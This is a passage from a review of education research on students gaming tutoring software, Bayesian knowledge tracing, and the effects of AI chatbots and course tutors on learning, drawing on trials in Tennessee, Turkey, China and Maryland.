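The evidence on planning is weak. Planning appeared in 8 of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the other 78, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55 for the odds ratio, but so few clips can't support such a precise estimate. The result on reading is stronger but partly circular, because the researchers identified gaming partly by heavy use of hints, and students who open more hints have more to read aloud. Still, the recordings show that students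 who game may be working quite hard to get an answer accepted. Urging them to concentrate would do little good, because the problem is what they are trying to achieve.

### Khanmigo in remedial maths

The logs from Oreopoulos and Low's trial of Khanmigo record how students sought help in ordinary classrooms over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, usually in groups of four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which guided students with questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions.

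This produced 53 grade-level clusters, 28 with the program and 25 without. Because the sessions were mandatory, the trial largely avoided the problem of students never turning up. However, in 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades used different maths programs in at least some of their remedial sessions, so the trial didn't compare software with no software.

Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Their maths scores rose about 0.06 SD more per school year than those of the other grades. The difference was 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practised more. These averages include students who had left remediation because their scores had improved. For a student who took part for the whole second year, the implied effect is 0.14 SD.

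The effects are small and uncertain. The first year's effect was 0.02 SD and could have been zero. The second year's effect was statistically significant by the usual standard, but the estimate for both years together fell just short. Oreopoulos and Low had also planned to use the state's annual maths test as a main outcome, but those results were not yet final when they published in August 2026.

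The gains probably came mostly from practice rather than conversation. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor had found about 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used their time most efficiently. In the grades with Khanmigo, students who mastered more skills each week gained more, but after the researchers accounted for mastery, students who chatted more did not. No students were randomly assigned to chat more, so this comparison can't establish what caused the gains.

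Students wrote little to the tutor. In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to practice records for 563 students. Although 96% of them had tried the tutor, the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions that contained a mistake and sent it no messages on two out of three practice days. When students did write after a mistake, they typically sent three messages per exchange.

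The largest group of messages, 39.4%, were numbers or short phrases that answered Khanmigo's questions. Another 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, 12.6% were low-effort messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9.3% had nothing to do with maths. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student asked what "perpendicular" meant, a simple form of instrumental help-seeking. Another had noticed a mistake but demanded the answer instead of trying again, writing "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again" (the researchers lightly altered the wording).

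Short answers may show minimal effort, but they may also show students doing what Khanmigo asked. If it asks for the area of a rectangle, "48" is a good reply. Students who write nothing after a mistake may be avoiding help, or they may have fixed the slip themselves or asked their teacher. The logs don't show which of these students needed help. Having to open the chat window probably wasn't what stopped students from writing, because they wrote no more often after Khan Academy made it open by default in January 2026. That change came some time before a larger redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice.

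Oreopoulos and Low did not measure self-regulation, so their trial can't show whether students who regulated their study well asked better questions or gained more. All the students were in remediation when they entered the trial, so the sample leaves out most students who are strong in math. Among those included, the researchers found almost no difference in benefit by starting score, family income, race, sex or special education status.

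But those comparisons are too imprecise to show that everyone benefited equally, and the trial could have missed a gap large enough to matter. The program's average effect was 0.04 SD per term. Students eligible for free or reduced-price meals gained an estimated 0.005 SD more than others, with a margin of error of about 0.04, as large as the average effect. For students whose starting scores differed by one standard deviation, the estimated difference in gains was 0.013 SD, with a margin of about 0.08.

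### How a tutor estimates what a student knows

Guessing and asking for hints also affect what the program does next. Many tutoring systems use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, to decide when a student can move on. The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and after each answer it updates the probability that the student knows it.

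The method uses four numbers for each skill. Suppose a student has a 0.3 chance of knowing how to combine percentage cuts at the start. A student who doesn't know the skill has a 0.3 chance of guessing the right answer, and one who knows it has a 0.1 chance of slipping. After each problem, a student who didn't know the skill has a 0.1 chance of having learned it.

Among 100 such students attempting the first problem, 30 would know the skill, and 27 of them would answer correctly. Of the 70 who don't know it, 21 would guess correctly. So 27 of the 48 students who answer correctly, or 56%, already know the skill. A tenth of the other 44% then learn it from the problem, which raises the estimate to 61%.

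Yudelson (2016), in *Individualizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, gives the general formulas. For a correct answer, they are:

**P(known, given a correct answer) = P(known) × (1 − slip) ÷ [P(known) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(known)) × guess]**

**new estimate = P(known, given the answer) + [1 − P(known, given the answer)] × learning**

Repeating the calculation for four correct answers in a row gives these results:

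| Correct answer | Estimate before | After counting the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| Second | 0.606 | 0.822 | 0.840 |
| Third | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Fourth | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

Systems often let a student move on once the estimate reaches 0.95. A third correct answer leaves it just short, and a fourth raises it to 0.983, whether the student understood the problems, guessed the answers or copied them from a chatbot. Someone who knows nothing has less than a 1% chance of guessing four in a row at these odds, but on questions with two options the chance is one in 16, and a student who keeps guessing gets more tries at a run of four.

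Designers limit gaming by scoring only the first attempt at each step. Yudelson notes that this is the traditional approach and that asking for a hint also counts as not getting the step right. A student who tries every option until one turns green completes the step, but if the first try was wrong, the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the program sets more problems. This keeps students from moving on too early, but it can also create a loop like the one in the Minnesota family, where a boy who guessed to finish sooner got more homework.

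The rule also penalizes students who ask for help sensibly. Suppose Amina has answered three problems correctly, has an estimate of 0.946 and is unsure about the fourth problem. Asking for a hint lowers her estimate to 0.74, and she then needs two more correct answers to pass, whereas a lucky guess lets her pass at once. The rule reasonably treats a hint request as a sign that she doesn't fully know the skill, and two more problems may help her. But a student who mainly wants to finish has a reason to guess instead of asking, so a rule that discourages gaming within a step may encourage help avoidance.

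One student's guessing can also affect other students, because developers usually set the four numbers by fitting the model to many students' records. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added simulated gaming to records from two maths tutors to see how much it disrupted three kinds of model. Random guessing harmed their predictions most. Real students probably game less randomly than the simulated ones, so it is hard to judge how large the effect is in a working tutor.

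### One model for fast and slow learners

Knowledge tracing can also misjudge students who never game. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated two groups of students who all started without a skill. Fast learners had a 30% chance of learning it from each problem, and slow learners a 5% chance. The researchers fitted a single model to a mixture of the two groups, as a developer would with real data, and got a learning rate of about 10%.

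For slow learners, this average is about twice the true rate. The program's estimate of their knowledge therefore rises faster than their actual knowledge, and it moves some of them on too soon. The opposite happens with fast learners. Doroudi and Brunskill compared the single model with other rules by running thousands of simulated students through each.

| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who passed without learning the skill | Fast learners who passed without learning the skill | Needless problems, slow and fast learners |
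|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 and 5.1 |
| A separate model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 and 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 and 9.8 |

The last column is the average number of extra problems among students who had learned the skill. With a difference of about five percentage points, over a course of 100 such skills, a slow learner would move on from five or six without having learned them, while a fast learner would usually move on from none. Later skills often depend on earlier ones, so the gaps could build up.

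Corbett and Anderson saw this problem when they introduced the method. They reported that below-average students got more practice than others but still "less remedial practice than they need". They tried adjusting the model to each student. In later experiments, however, weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

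One explanation, from Doroudi and Brunskill, is that people may learn gradually, while knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. When they simulated gradual learners, knowledge tracing let fast learners move on with a 56% chance of getting the next problem right and slow learners with a 45% chance, even though each group had its own model. A model built for gradual learning raised both figures to about 96%, but it gave slow learners about 19 unnecessary problems each when their learning was actually sudden.

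Even so, knowledge tracing is no worse than treating everyone alike. If every student did the same number of problems, getting the gap as low as the single model does would take an average of about 46 needless problems per student. The study simulated only one skill and two learning speeds, and its slow learners are not necessarily poor self-regulators. A student who skims the feedback could learn as little from each problem as one who lacks the background to follow it, and the model would treat them identically.

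Real students differ in ways that a single model misses. Yudelson fitted several models to the records of 336 students learning linear inequalities. Some of the models weighted both differences between students and differences between skills when estimating what a student knew at the start and how quickly they learned. In those models, student differences counted for roughly twice as much as skill differences. But accounting for individual students made predictions only about one percentage point more accurate, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might see little reason to do so.

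In a randomised study of the program ALEKS, Matayoshi and colleagues found that a stricter mastery rule modestly improved how much students remembered. But raising the threshold is not a simple solution, because the same threshold can be lenient in one program and strict in another, as Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) show in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*. They applied 12 thresholds and six models to past records from four learning platforms. On American middle school maths data, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students move on in 89% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing but only 11% under a neural network. The neural network estimates the chance that the next answer will be correct rather than the chance that the student knows the skill, and even students who know a skill sometimes slip.

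Stricter thresholds also did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between students with strong and weak earlier results. Where the gap did appear to narrow, this was partly because the comparison left out students who hadn't reached the threshold, and fewer of the weaker students had reached it. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter reached the threshold 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter. Meng and colleagues analysed old records and did not assign students to different thresholds, so they can't say how the weaker students would have fared with the extra practice.

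## When learners take the answer instead of doing the work

Gaming a tutoring program takes some effort, but a student using a chatbot only has to paste in the question. Offloading means letting the tutor do the thinking that an exercise should train. If Amina copies £50 from a chatbot, her homework is correct, but she has skipped the useful part, working out that the second cut applies to an already reduced price.

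Students practise by doing homework, but teachers mark the answers. When students had to work out the answers themselves, a good mark was fair evidence that they had practised. A chatbot can now supply the answers, so marks can rise while students learn less. Microsoft's review of the research, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), warns that students may not develop reasoning and analysis if they use AI to skip the struggle of acquiring a skill.

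Some offloading is harmless. Amina loses nothing by dividing 36 by 0.72 on a calculator if the lesson is about percentages, but she would miss the practice she needs if it were about long division. According to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), offloading can free students to explore more ideas, but it can also spare them the effort they would have learned from. The student has to judge which is happening, usually when she is tired and wants to finish.

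### Better practice, worse tests

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on offloading, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial used four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised and then took a test without help.

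One group practised without AI. Another had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would simply give them the answer, and a third had a version that the researchers had set up to give hints instead. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who worked without AI:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Score on the unassisted test |
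|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Suppose students working alone solved four out of ten practice problems and later averaged 60 marks on the test. Those with the plain chatbot would then have solved about six problems but averaged about 50 marks, and those with the hints would have solved about nine and averaged about 60. Ranking the groups by practice would have put the students working alone last, even though they did about as well on the test as the hint group and better than the plain chatbot group.

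The first version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and did worse without it. Hints largely prevented the harm, but although the hint group did much better in practice, it showed no detectable gain on the test. A tutor that refuses to give answers can therefore still do enough of the work that correct practice answers are weak evidence of what the student has learned.

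The trial lasted only a few sessions, and students took the test right after practice. The trial can't show whether they would have learned to use the chatbot better over a year, or come to rely on it more.

### A learning penalty in ordinary homework

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied students who chose their own tools over a longer period. They surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in one county in central China, and matched the answers to up to three years of school records. By June 2025, around 80% said they used generative AI. The most popular tools were general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

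Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers compared changes over time. For a student who started using AI in September, they measured how much the student's scores had changed since August and subtracted the change over the same months among students who never started using it. If the first student's score fell from 100 to 80 and the others stayed at 100, the estimated effect is −20. The method assumes that without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount.

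Within about six months of students starting to use AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. (These percentages are relative to the average score of students not yet using AI.) Losses built up more slowly on the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, the losses reached 24% on the high school exam and 18% on the college exam.

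These effects are very large. The 20% fall equals 1.4 SD, partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks across seven to nine subjects, which reduces the differences between students and so shrinks the standard deviation. In maths alone, the loss was 0.84 SD. By comparison, the gain in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee was 0.06 SD a year.

Something else in students' lives could have changed when they started using AI and caused the decline. A boy who loses interest in school might start copying from a chatbot and also stop revising, and the comparison would count his whole decline as an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had nearly identical exam scores before anyone started, and that only five students who weren't using AI had a fall that large over six months. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who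 reported five hours or more lost 30%. This pattern is what we would expect if AI did harm, but students chose their own hours, and the least interested may have chosen the most. Coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the result, but the size of the decline needs confirming in other school systems.

The homework records suggest how the damage happened. Students without AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months did. These fast finishers got very high homework marks and very low exam marks, as one would expect if the chatbot was doing the homework. Other AI users spent 50 to 65 minutes, about as long as many students without AI. They got higher homework marks than non-users who took the same time, and similar exam marks. They had been average students before they started using AI, so their results can't be explained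 simply by strong students using it well.

The researchers estimate that AI saved students two to three hours of homework a week, only 5 or 6% of their total study time, so lost time can't be the whole explanation. Homework makes students recall and use what they have learned, which teaches more per hour than most kinds of study. Students who copied their homework may also have copied smaller tasks, or followed less in class because they had not absorbed the previous lesson.

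### Who has more to lose

Strömberg and colleagues found that stronger students lost more. The loss was 24% among students in the top third of exam scores from before they used AI, and 16% among those in the bottom third. The achievement gap therefore narrowed by about half a standard deviation, although every group learned less. The top students probably didn't copy more, since students who outsourced their homework had similar earlier exam scores to those who didn't. They may have lost more because they had been getting more out of their homework.

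Copying can leave the gap between students almost unchanged even if good self-regulators copy much less than others. Suppose student A, who plans and monitors well, would gain 0.30 SD from a year of homework, and student B, who does neither, would gain 0.10 SD. If A copies 30% of the homework and B copies 80%, A loses 0.09 SD and B loses 0.08 SD, so the gap barely changes. If both would have gained 0.20 SD, the same copying rates would cause A to lose 0.06 SD and B to lose 0.16 SD, and the gap would widen by 0.10 SD. The effect on the gap depends on both who copies and how much they would have learned from the work they copied.

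The Chinese data can't show how much self-regulation matters, because nobody measured it. Strömberg and colleagues consider several reasons why some students kept spending a normal amount of time on homework, including motivation, stricter parents, knowing the risks of copying, and skill at learning with AI. They think motivation is the least likely, because the two groups had similar exam scores beforehand. That argument is weak, because students with very different levels of motivation can earn the same marks.

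### Why students may not notice

Students in the Chinese study who offloaded their homework to AI got better homework marks and saved about 20 minutes per assignment, but their exam results fell only over the following months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that such a gradual decline makes it hard for students and their parents to see the cause. Teachers may miss it too, because most see a student in only one subject, where falls of this size sometimes happen without AI.

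Students are also poor judges of how much they are learning. Strömberg and colleagues cite research by Deslauriers and others in which students at first took the effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly. Reading a chatbot's clear solution feels much easier. In the Turkish experiment, students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, this included high achievers.

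Amina could find out what she has learned in about two minutes by closing the chat and working out the original price of a coat that costs £63 after cuts of 30% and then 10%. If she gets £100, she has probably understood, but if she adds the cuts together and gets £105, she has only copied. She won't think to check unless she suspects a problem, though, and her homework is already marked correct. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania who built an AI tutor, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know".

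Doing the work instead of taking the answer requires self-regulation at every stage of Zimmerman's cycle. Amina has to decide in advance to try the problem first, stick to that when she could get the answer by pasting in the question, and test herself afterwards even though nobody will mark it. Older software did some of this for her, for example by showing the answer only after three hints, which at least made her wait.

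A student can also rely on a chatbot to check her work. Instead of testing her answer to a percentage problem by taking off 20% and then 10%, she can ask the chatbot whether it is right, and then what to study next. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, credit Fan and colleagues with documenting "metacognitive laziness", in which learners come to depend on AI to monitor their learning. This is a separate problem from copying, because a student could do every calculation herself and still never practise judging her own work.

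Yunus and colleagues studied StudyBuddy, a chatbot that vocational lecturers in Singapore helped design and gave to students preparing for exams. They surveyed and interviewed lecturers, read the chat logs and looked at exam results. Lecturers said that students asked fewer repeated questions and seemed more confident. But overall exam performance did not improve significantly, and the gap between high- and low-ability students widened.

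The researchers connect this to dependence on the chatbot and to students offloading their metacognition, but the evidence for that link is thin. They compared StudyBuddy's users with baseline cohorts, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Ability is also not the same as self-regulation. Chat logs record students' questions but not their thinking, and a student who asks the chatbot to check an answer may already have checked it herself.

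### Five ways of using the same chatbot

In a more detailed study, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tracked what individual students did with AI and how they scored without it. They recruited 318 university students to take a short course in either game theory or Python programming, which the students had not studied before. In each course, they randomly gave two-thirds of the students access to OpenAI's GPT-4o and barred the rest from using any LLM.

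The session lasted about two hours. Students took a short quiz on prerequisite maths or programming, studied videos and readings for 40 minutes, and spent 20 minutes on an assignment. They then had 20 minutes to review with answer keys before a 20-minute exam on new problems. Students with GPT could use it until the exam, which everyone took without it.

The researchers read the chat records from the assignment and noted whether each student had tried each problem before asking, what they asked for, and how their answer changed afterwards. They then gave each student one of five labels.

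| Main behaviour | What the student did | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Didn't use GPT for the assignment | 33 | 5 |
| Rote adoption | Took GPT's answers with little thought | 47 | 28 |
| Active trial | Tried the problem before asking | 47 | 16 |
| Verification | Checked or questioned GPT's answers | 7 | 5 |
| Error correction | Found and fixed GPT's mistakes | 24 | 0 |

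Students who tried first, checked or corrected tended to score higher on the exam than students without access to GPT. Those who copied from GPT, or had access but didn't use it, scored about the same as students without access. Unlike in Turkey, copying did not clearly harm learning, perhaps because students still had 40 minutes of teaching and a review with worked answers.

No Python students corrected GPT-4o's errors because it made almost none in that assignment. About half of them mainly copied, compared with 30% in game theory, where the model was less reliable. The courses differed in other ways, so reliability may not fully explain the gap. Still, as models improve, students will have fewer mistakes to catch and less reason to look for them.

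The payment scheme may also have encouraged copying. Students earned bonuses for high scores, and the assignment made up 40% of the score. Finishing it in 10 minutes instead of 20 multiplied that part of the score by 1.5. Schools create a similar incentive when homework counts towards the final grade.

Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more background knowledge generally used GPT more actively. In game theory, the percentage of students who tried first, checked or corrected rose by 16 or 17 points with each step from the low to the middle to the high group, whether students were grouped by university rank or by background knowledge. Yi and colleagues then examined how much of these students' exam advantage was linked to this behaviour.

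They first estimated how many extra exam points went with each step up in background among students with GPT. Then they estimated it again while holding constant whether the student had used GPT actively. The drop between the two estimates, divided by the first, is the share that behaviour accounts for:

**share = (points per step − points per step with behaviour held constant) ÷ points per step**

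For prior knowledge in game theory, this is (1.212 − 0.983) ÷ 1.212, or 18.9%.

| Course and background | Extra points per step | With behaviour held constant | Share linked to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory, university rank | 1.77 | 1.52 | 13.7% |
| Game theory, prior knowledge | 1.21 | 0.98 | 18.9% |
| Python, university rank | 2.24 | 1.55 | 30.5% |
| Python, prior knowledge | 2.75 | 1.88 | 31.7% |

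Most of the advantage therefore remained in both courses. Yi and colleagues write that accounting for behaviour "substantially weakens or eliminates" the link with background. "Eliminates" refers to Python, where the remaining links were no longer statistically significant. But more than two-thirds of the original estimate remained, and with only 54 Python students who had GPT, the analysis could easily miss a real link.

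Even the shares in the table may overstate what better habits would achieve. The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT, but not how students used it, which partly reflects their understanding. Students need to understand some game theory to attempt a problem, and more to spot GPT's mistake, so comparing them by what they chose to do can make a habit look more effective than it is. Some groups were also tiny. Only seven students in one course and five in the other mainly verified answers.

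Only the comparison with students who had no GPT can show whether access widened the gap. In all four comparisons, the estimated benefit of GPT was larger for students with stronger backgrounds. The difference was about one point per step up in background for Python and almost nothing for game theory, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In game theory, the figures imply that a step up in prior knowledge was worth about 1.18 exam points without GPT and 1.21 with it, so better-prepared students had nearly the same advantage either way.

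Yi and colleagues did not measure self-regulation. Their background measures were a quiz score and university rank, although trying a problem first and checking the reply do look like planning and monitoring. Some of the students who used GPT passively seem to have recognised the risk, since concern about relying too much on AI rose more during the session among passive users than among active users.

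### Students who use AI well on their own

However, many learners use AI sensibly when left free. Yi and colleagues gave GPT to 212 students, of whom 99 mainly tried first, checked or corrected, while 75 mainly copied. In China, some students used AI for months without any visible loss. The penalty after five months of use also shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Students who had started in October 2022 improved similarly over the same period, so different people taking up AI can't fully explain the change. Students or their teachers may have been learning to handle it.

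AI can also produce lasting learning. In a randomised study by Reyes and colleagues, university students used AI while learning a new concept and writing about it. They learned more, and the gain was still there a week later. With AI, they spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but a week later they wrote better ones without it. This later improvement was larger among students who had asked for explanations. Those who had asked AI to write text produced better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared once they lost access.

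These students had one task about one concept. Teenagers with homework in nine subjects have more reason to save time, and most of the Chinese students seem to have done so. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 73.8% of university students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The researchers caution that this isn't direct evidence of offloading, since a student who asks for an explanation may be trying hard to understand.

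Reviews of the research suggest that students generally learn more when AI gives explanations or practice than when it does the work for them, but neither kind of use helps consistently. In November 2026, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on AI in schools that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the newly added studies of students came from American schools. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, published in Education Week, Schwartz (2026) writes that some uses looked more promising than others, but nearly all came with caveats. In the March edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) wrote that causal research had largely not examined AI's effect on educational equity.

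Even if learners use automated tutors sensibly on average, the gap between them could widen, because the sensible users may be the ones who already regulate their study well. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, found an average benefit of 0.86 SD for students with strong self-regulation and 0.28 SD for those with weak self-regulation. If those figures are right, students with strong self-regulation gain about three times as much.

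Differences between subgroups in a meta-analysis are open to doubt because they can come from the studies rather than the students, for example if one group's studies used easier tests or better tutors. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, also reports that an audit of meta-analyses on AI in education found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. A more direct approach is to measure self-regulation first and then vary students' access to AI, for instance by comparing free with delayed access, as an experiment in Berlin did.

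## What happens when a tutor displaces teachers and coursework

A student who never copies from a chatbot can still learn less because of it. She may ask it questions she would have asked her teacher, or skip a class because she can get an explanation at home. Any learning lost through this displacement has to be subtracted from what the tutor teaches.

An automated tutor can replace a teacher's explanations fairly well, but classes, deadlines and discussions also give students outside structure for their studying. A quiz on Friday makes students revise on Thursday, whether or not they are good at planning. If Amina asks a tutor at ten at night why she can't add two percentage cuts together, she may get a better answer than her teacher would have given. But her teacher never hears the question, so doesn't find out that the lesson confused her.

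Students who plan well depend less on the structure that coursework provides. Suppose student A regulates study well and student B doesn't, but a weekly quiz gets both to study three hours a week. Without the quiz, A would still study for two and a half hours a week and B for one. Over a 14-week term, A would lose seven hours of study and B would lose 28. A would lose as much learning as B only if A learned four times as much per hour.

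Displacement is not inevitable, and some of it is harmless, such as asking software instead of a teacher when an essay is due. In an experiment in Berlin, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that AI tutoring improved student learning without crowding out reading effort. But the experiment covered only a short study period before an exam, with no lectures or weekly assignments to displace.

### The University of Maryland trial

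The University of Maryland built a chatbot tutor called the Virtual Study Assistant and tested it in real courses over a whole semester. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study its effects before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. Rice and several of the university's technology staff co-wrote the paper, so if anything they had reason to hope for favorable results.

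The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from English and maths to biology and social science. The instructors were volunteers; in *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, the University of Maryland asked for people teaching large courses with at least two instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the tutor to their course sites.

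The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew mainly on materials the instructor had selected, such as slides, readings and lecture transcripts. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. Nobody had to use the tutor, but the researchers gave instructors how-to guides, suggested talking points and a weekly email about how much their students were using it.

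Liu and colleagues' clearest results come from comparing sections of the same course. The last column shows roughly where a student in the middle of the group would rank after a change of that size.

| Outcome in sections with the tutor | Difference (SD) | Middle student moves to about the |
|---|---|---|
| Final course grade | −0.37 | 36th percentile |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 | 36th percentile |
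| Days active on the course site | −0.51 | 31st percentile |
| Recorded participation | −0.90 | 18th percentile |

Recorded participation includes posting in discussions, submitting assignments and taking quizzes. Homework scores either fell or showed no effect. When Liu and colleagues included the groups of merely similar courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, with p < 0.10. This means that if the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in ten, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually require. (Another version of the paper puts this estimate at 0.27.)

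The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students. If a quarter of the students were first-generation and their loss was exactly double, an average loss of 0.29 SD would mean a loss of about 0.46 SD for them and 0.23 SD for everyone else. The gap between the groups would then have grown by 0.23 SD in one semester. But Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the tutor affected some groups more than others. Hispanic students were more likely to use it than white students.

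### A large effect from a tool that few students opened

Only about 15% of students with access to the tutor ever used it, and about 40% of those users had a single session. Most courses had almost no use, and what use there was clustered in one or two science and technology courses around exam dates. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) argues that a tool so few students used should have had an average effect close to zero, and that a reader could reasonably dismiss the paper's findings on these grounds alone.

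The size of the declines supports this. If the tutor affected only the 15% of students in the same-course sections who used it, an average fall of 0.37 SD would mean that users' grades fell by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. Their participation would have fallen by 6 SD, which is not plausible.

Students also asked the tutor too few questions to explain why they stopped visiting the course site. They made 3,460 requests, according to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026). If about half of the 2,379 students had the tutor, that is roughly three requests per student with access over the semester. Only 7.6% of the requests concerned course logistics, so asking the tutor about deadlines can't be the main reason students stopped visiting the site.

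If the effect is real, most of it must have reached students who never opened the tutor. L O L G O P writes that grades fell among these students, and suggests that an official tutor made AI seem expected or permitted. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT or another chatbot for their coursework. Liu and colleagues also say that the results depend on the wider AI environment. This explanation is possible, but students in the other sections had the same chatbots on their phones. The official tutor must therefore have led many more students to use unofficial ones, which the university's logs can't show because they cover only its own tutor.

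Instructors may also have changed what they did, though this is speculation. An instructor who believes that software is answering students' questions might send fewer reminders or start fewer discussions. The tutor would then displace some of the structure that instructors provide to all students, including those who never used it.

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from a survey. In the sections with the tutor, users were more likely than non-users to report asking the instructor fewer questions about the course and sending fewer messages. But students chose whether to use the tutor, and those who did may already have preferred not to write to a professor.

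### Thirty instructors

The other possible explanation is chance. The trial had thousands of students, but the researchers randomised instructors, and instructors differ in how they grade. If several of the stricter graders happened to get the tutor, their students would have lower grades even if they never opened it.

How likely this is depends on how much instructors differ and how many there are. Suppose, as an invented example, that average grades vary between instructors of the same course with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the scale used for students. With 15 instructors on each side, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.37 in either direction about once in 90 trials. With six on each side, it would do so about once in nine. The problem is worst for the result that looks strongest, the comparison of sections of the same course, because it used only some of the 30 instructors.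 The usual methods of calculating uncertainty also tend to understate it when there are so few instructors.

The same objection applies to participation on a course site, probably more strongly. If one instructor sets a weekly online quiz and another hands out worksheets in class, the second instructor's students will have fewer recorded actions however hard they work. A student who downloads all the slides in September and reads them offline will also look inactive. Missing assignments would be a cause for concern, but the combined measure doesn't distinguish them from missing discussion posts.

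Grades are an imperfect measure of learning. Where quizzes and discussion posts earn marks, students who skip them get lower grades even if they know just as much. Using chatbots on assignments can also raise marks, and one researcher told Kapoor of UC Berkeley that it may inflate a whole course's grades. An exam without AI, marked by someone who didn't know which sections had the tutor, would have been a much better measure.

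The first-generation result is weaker than the main one because it divides the same 30 instructors' students into smaller groups. It also compares students by family background, not self-regulation, and first-generation students may differ from others in money, working hours or comfort talking to professors. The result is consistent with the idea that students who rely on a course's structure lose most when it weakens, but several other explanations fit equally well.

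The trial is therefore good evidence that most students will ignore an optional tutor, but weak evidence that offering one lowers grades. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release, and quotes Rice as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study."

Other experiments with course tutors have found no such harm. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a randomised trial of a similar tutor in an introductory marketing course, found no significant differences in performance, interest or confidence. Lau (2026) registered a trial, *AI Tutor in the Business Economics Classroom*, that could test displacement more directly. Lau planned to randomly vary how many emails students in the same class received encouraging them to use a tutor, and to track how much they used other learning resources. A strict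 grader would therefore affect every group equally.

### Software that adds structure

Liu released a second study in the same month and wanted people to read the two together. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the contrast. Around 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that could chat, draw on a virtual whiteboard and talk aloud. Teachers chose the problems and which students should do them.

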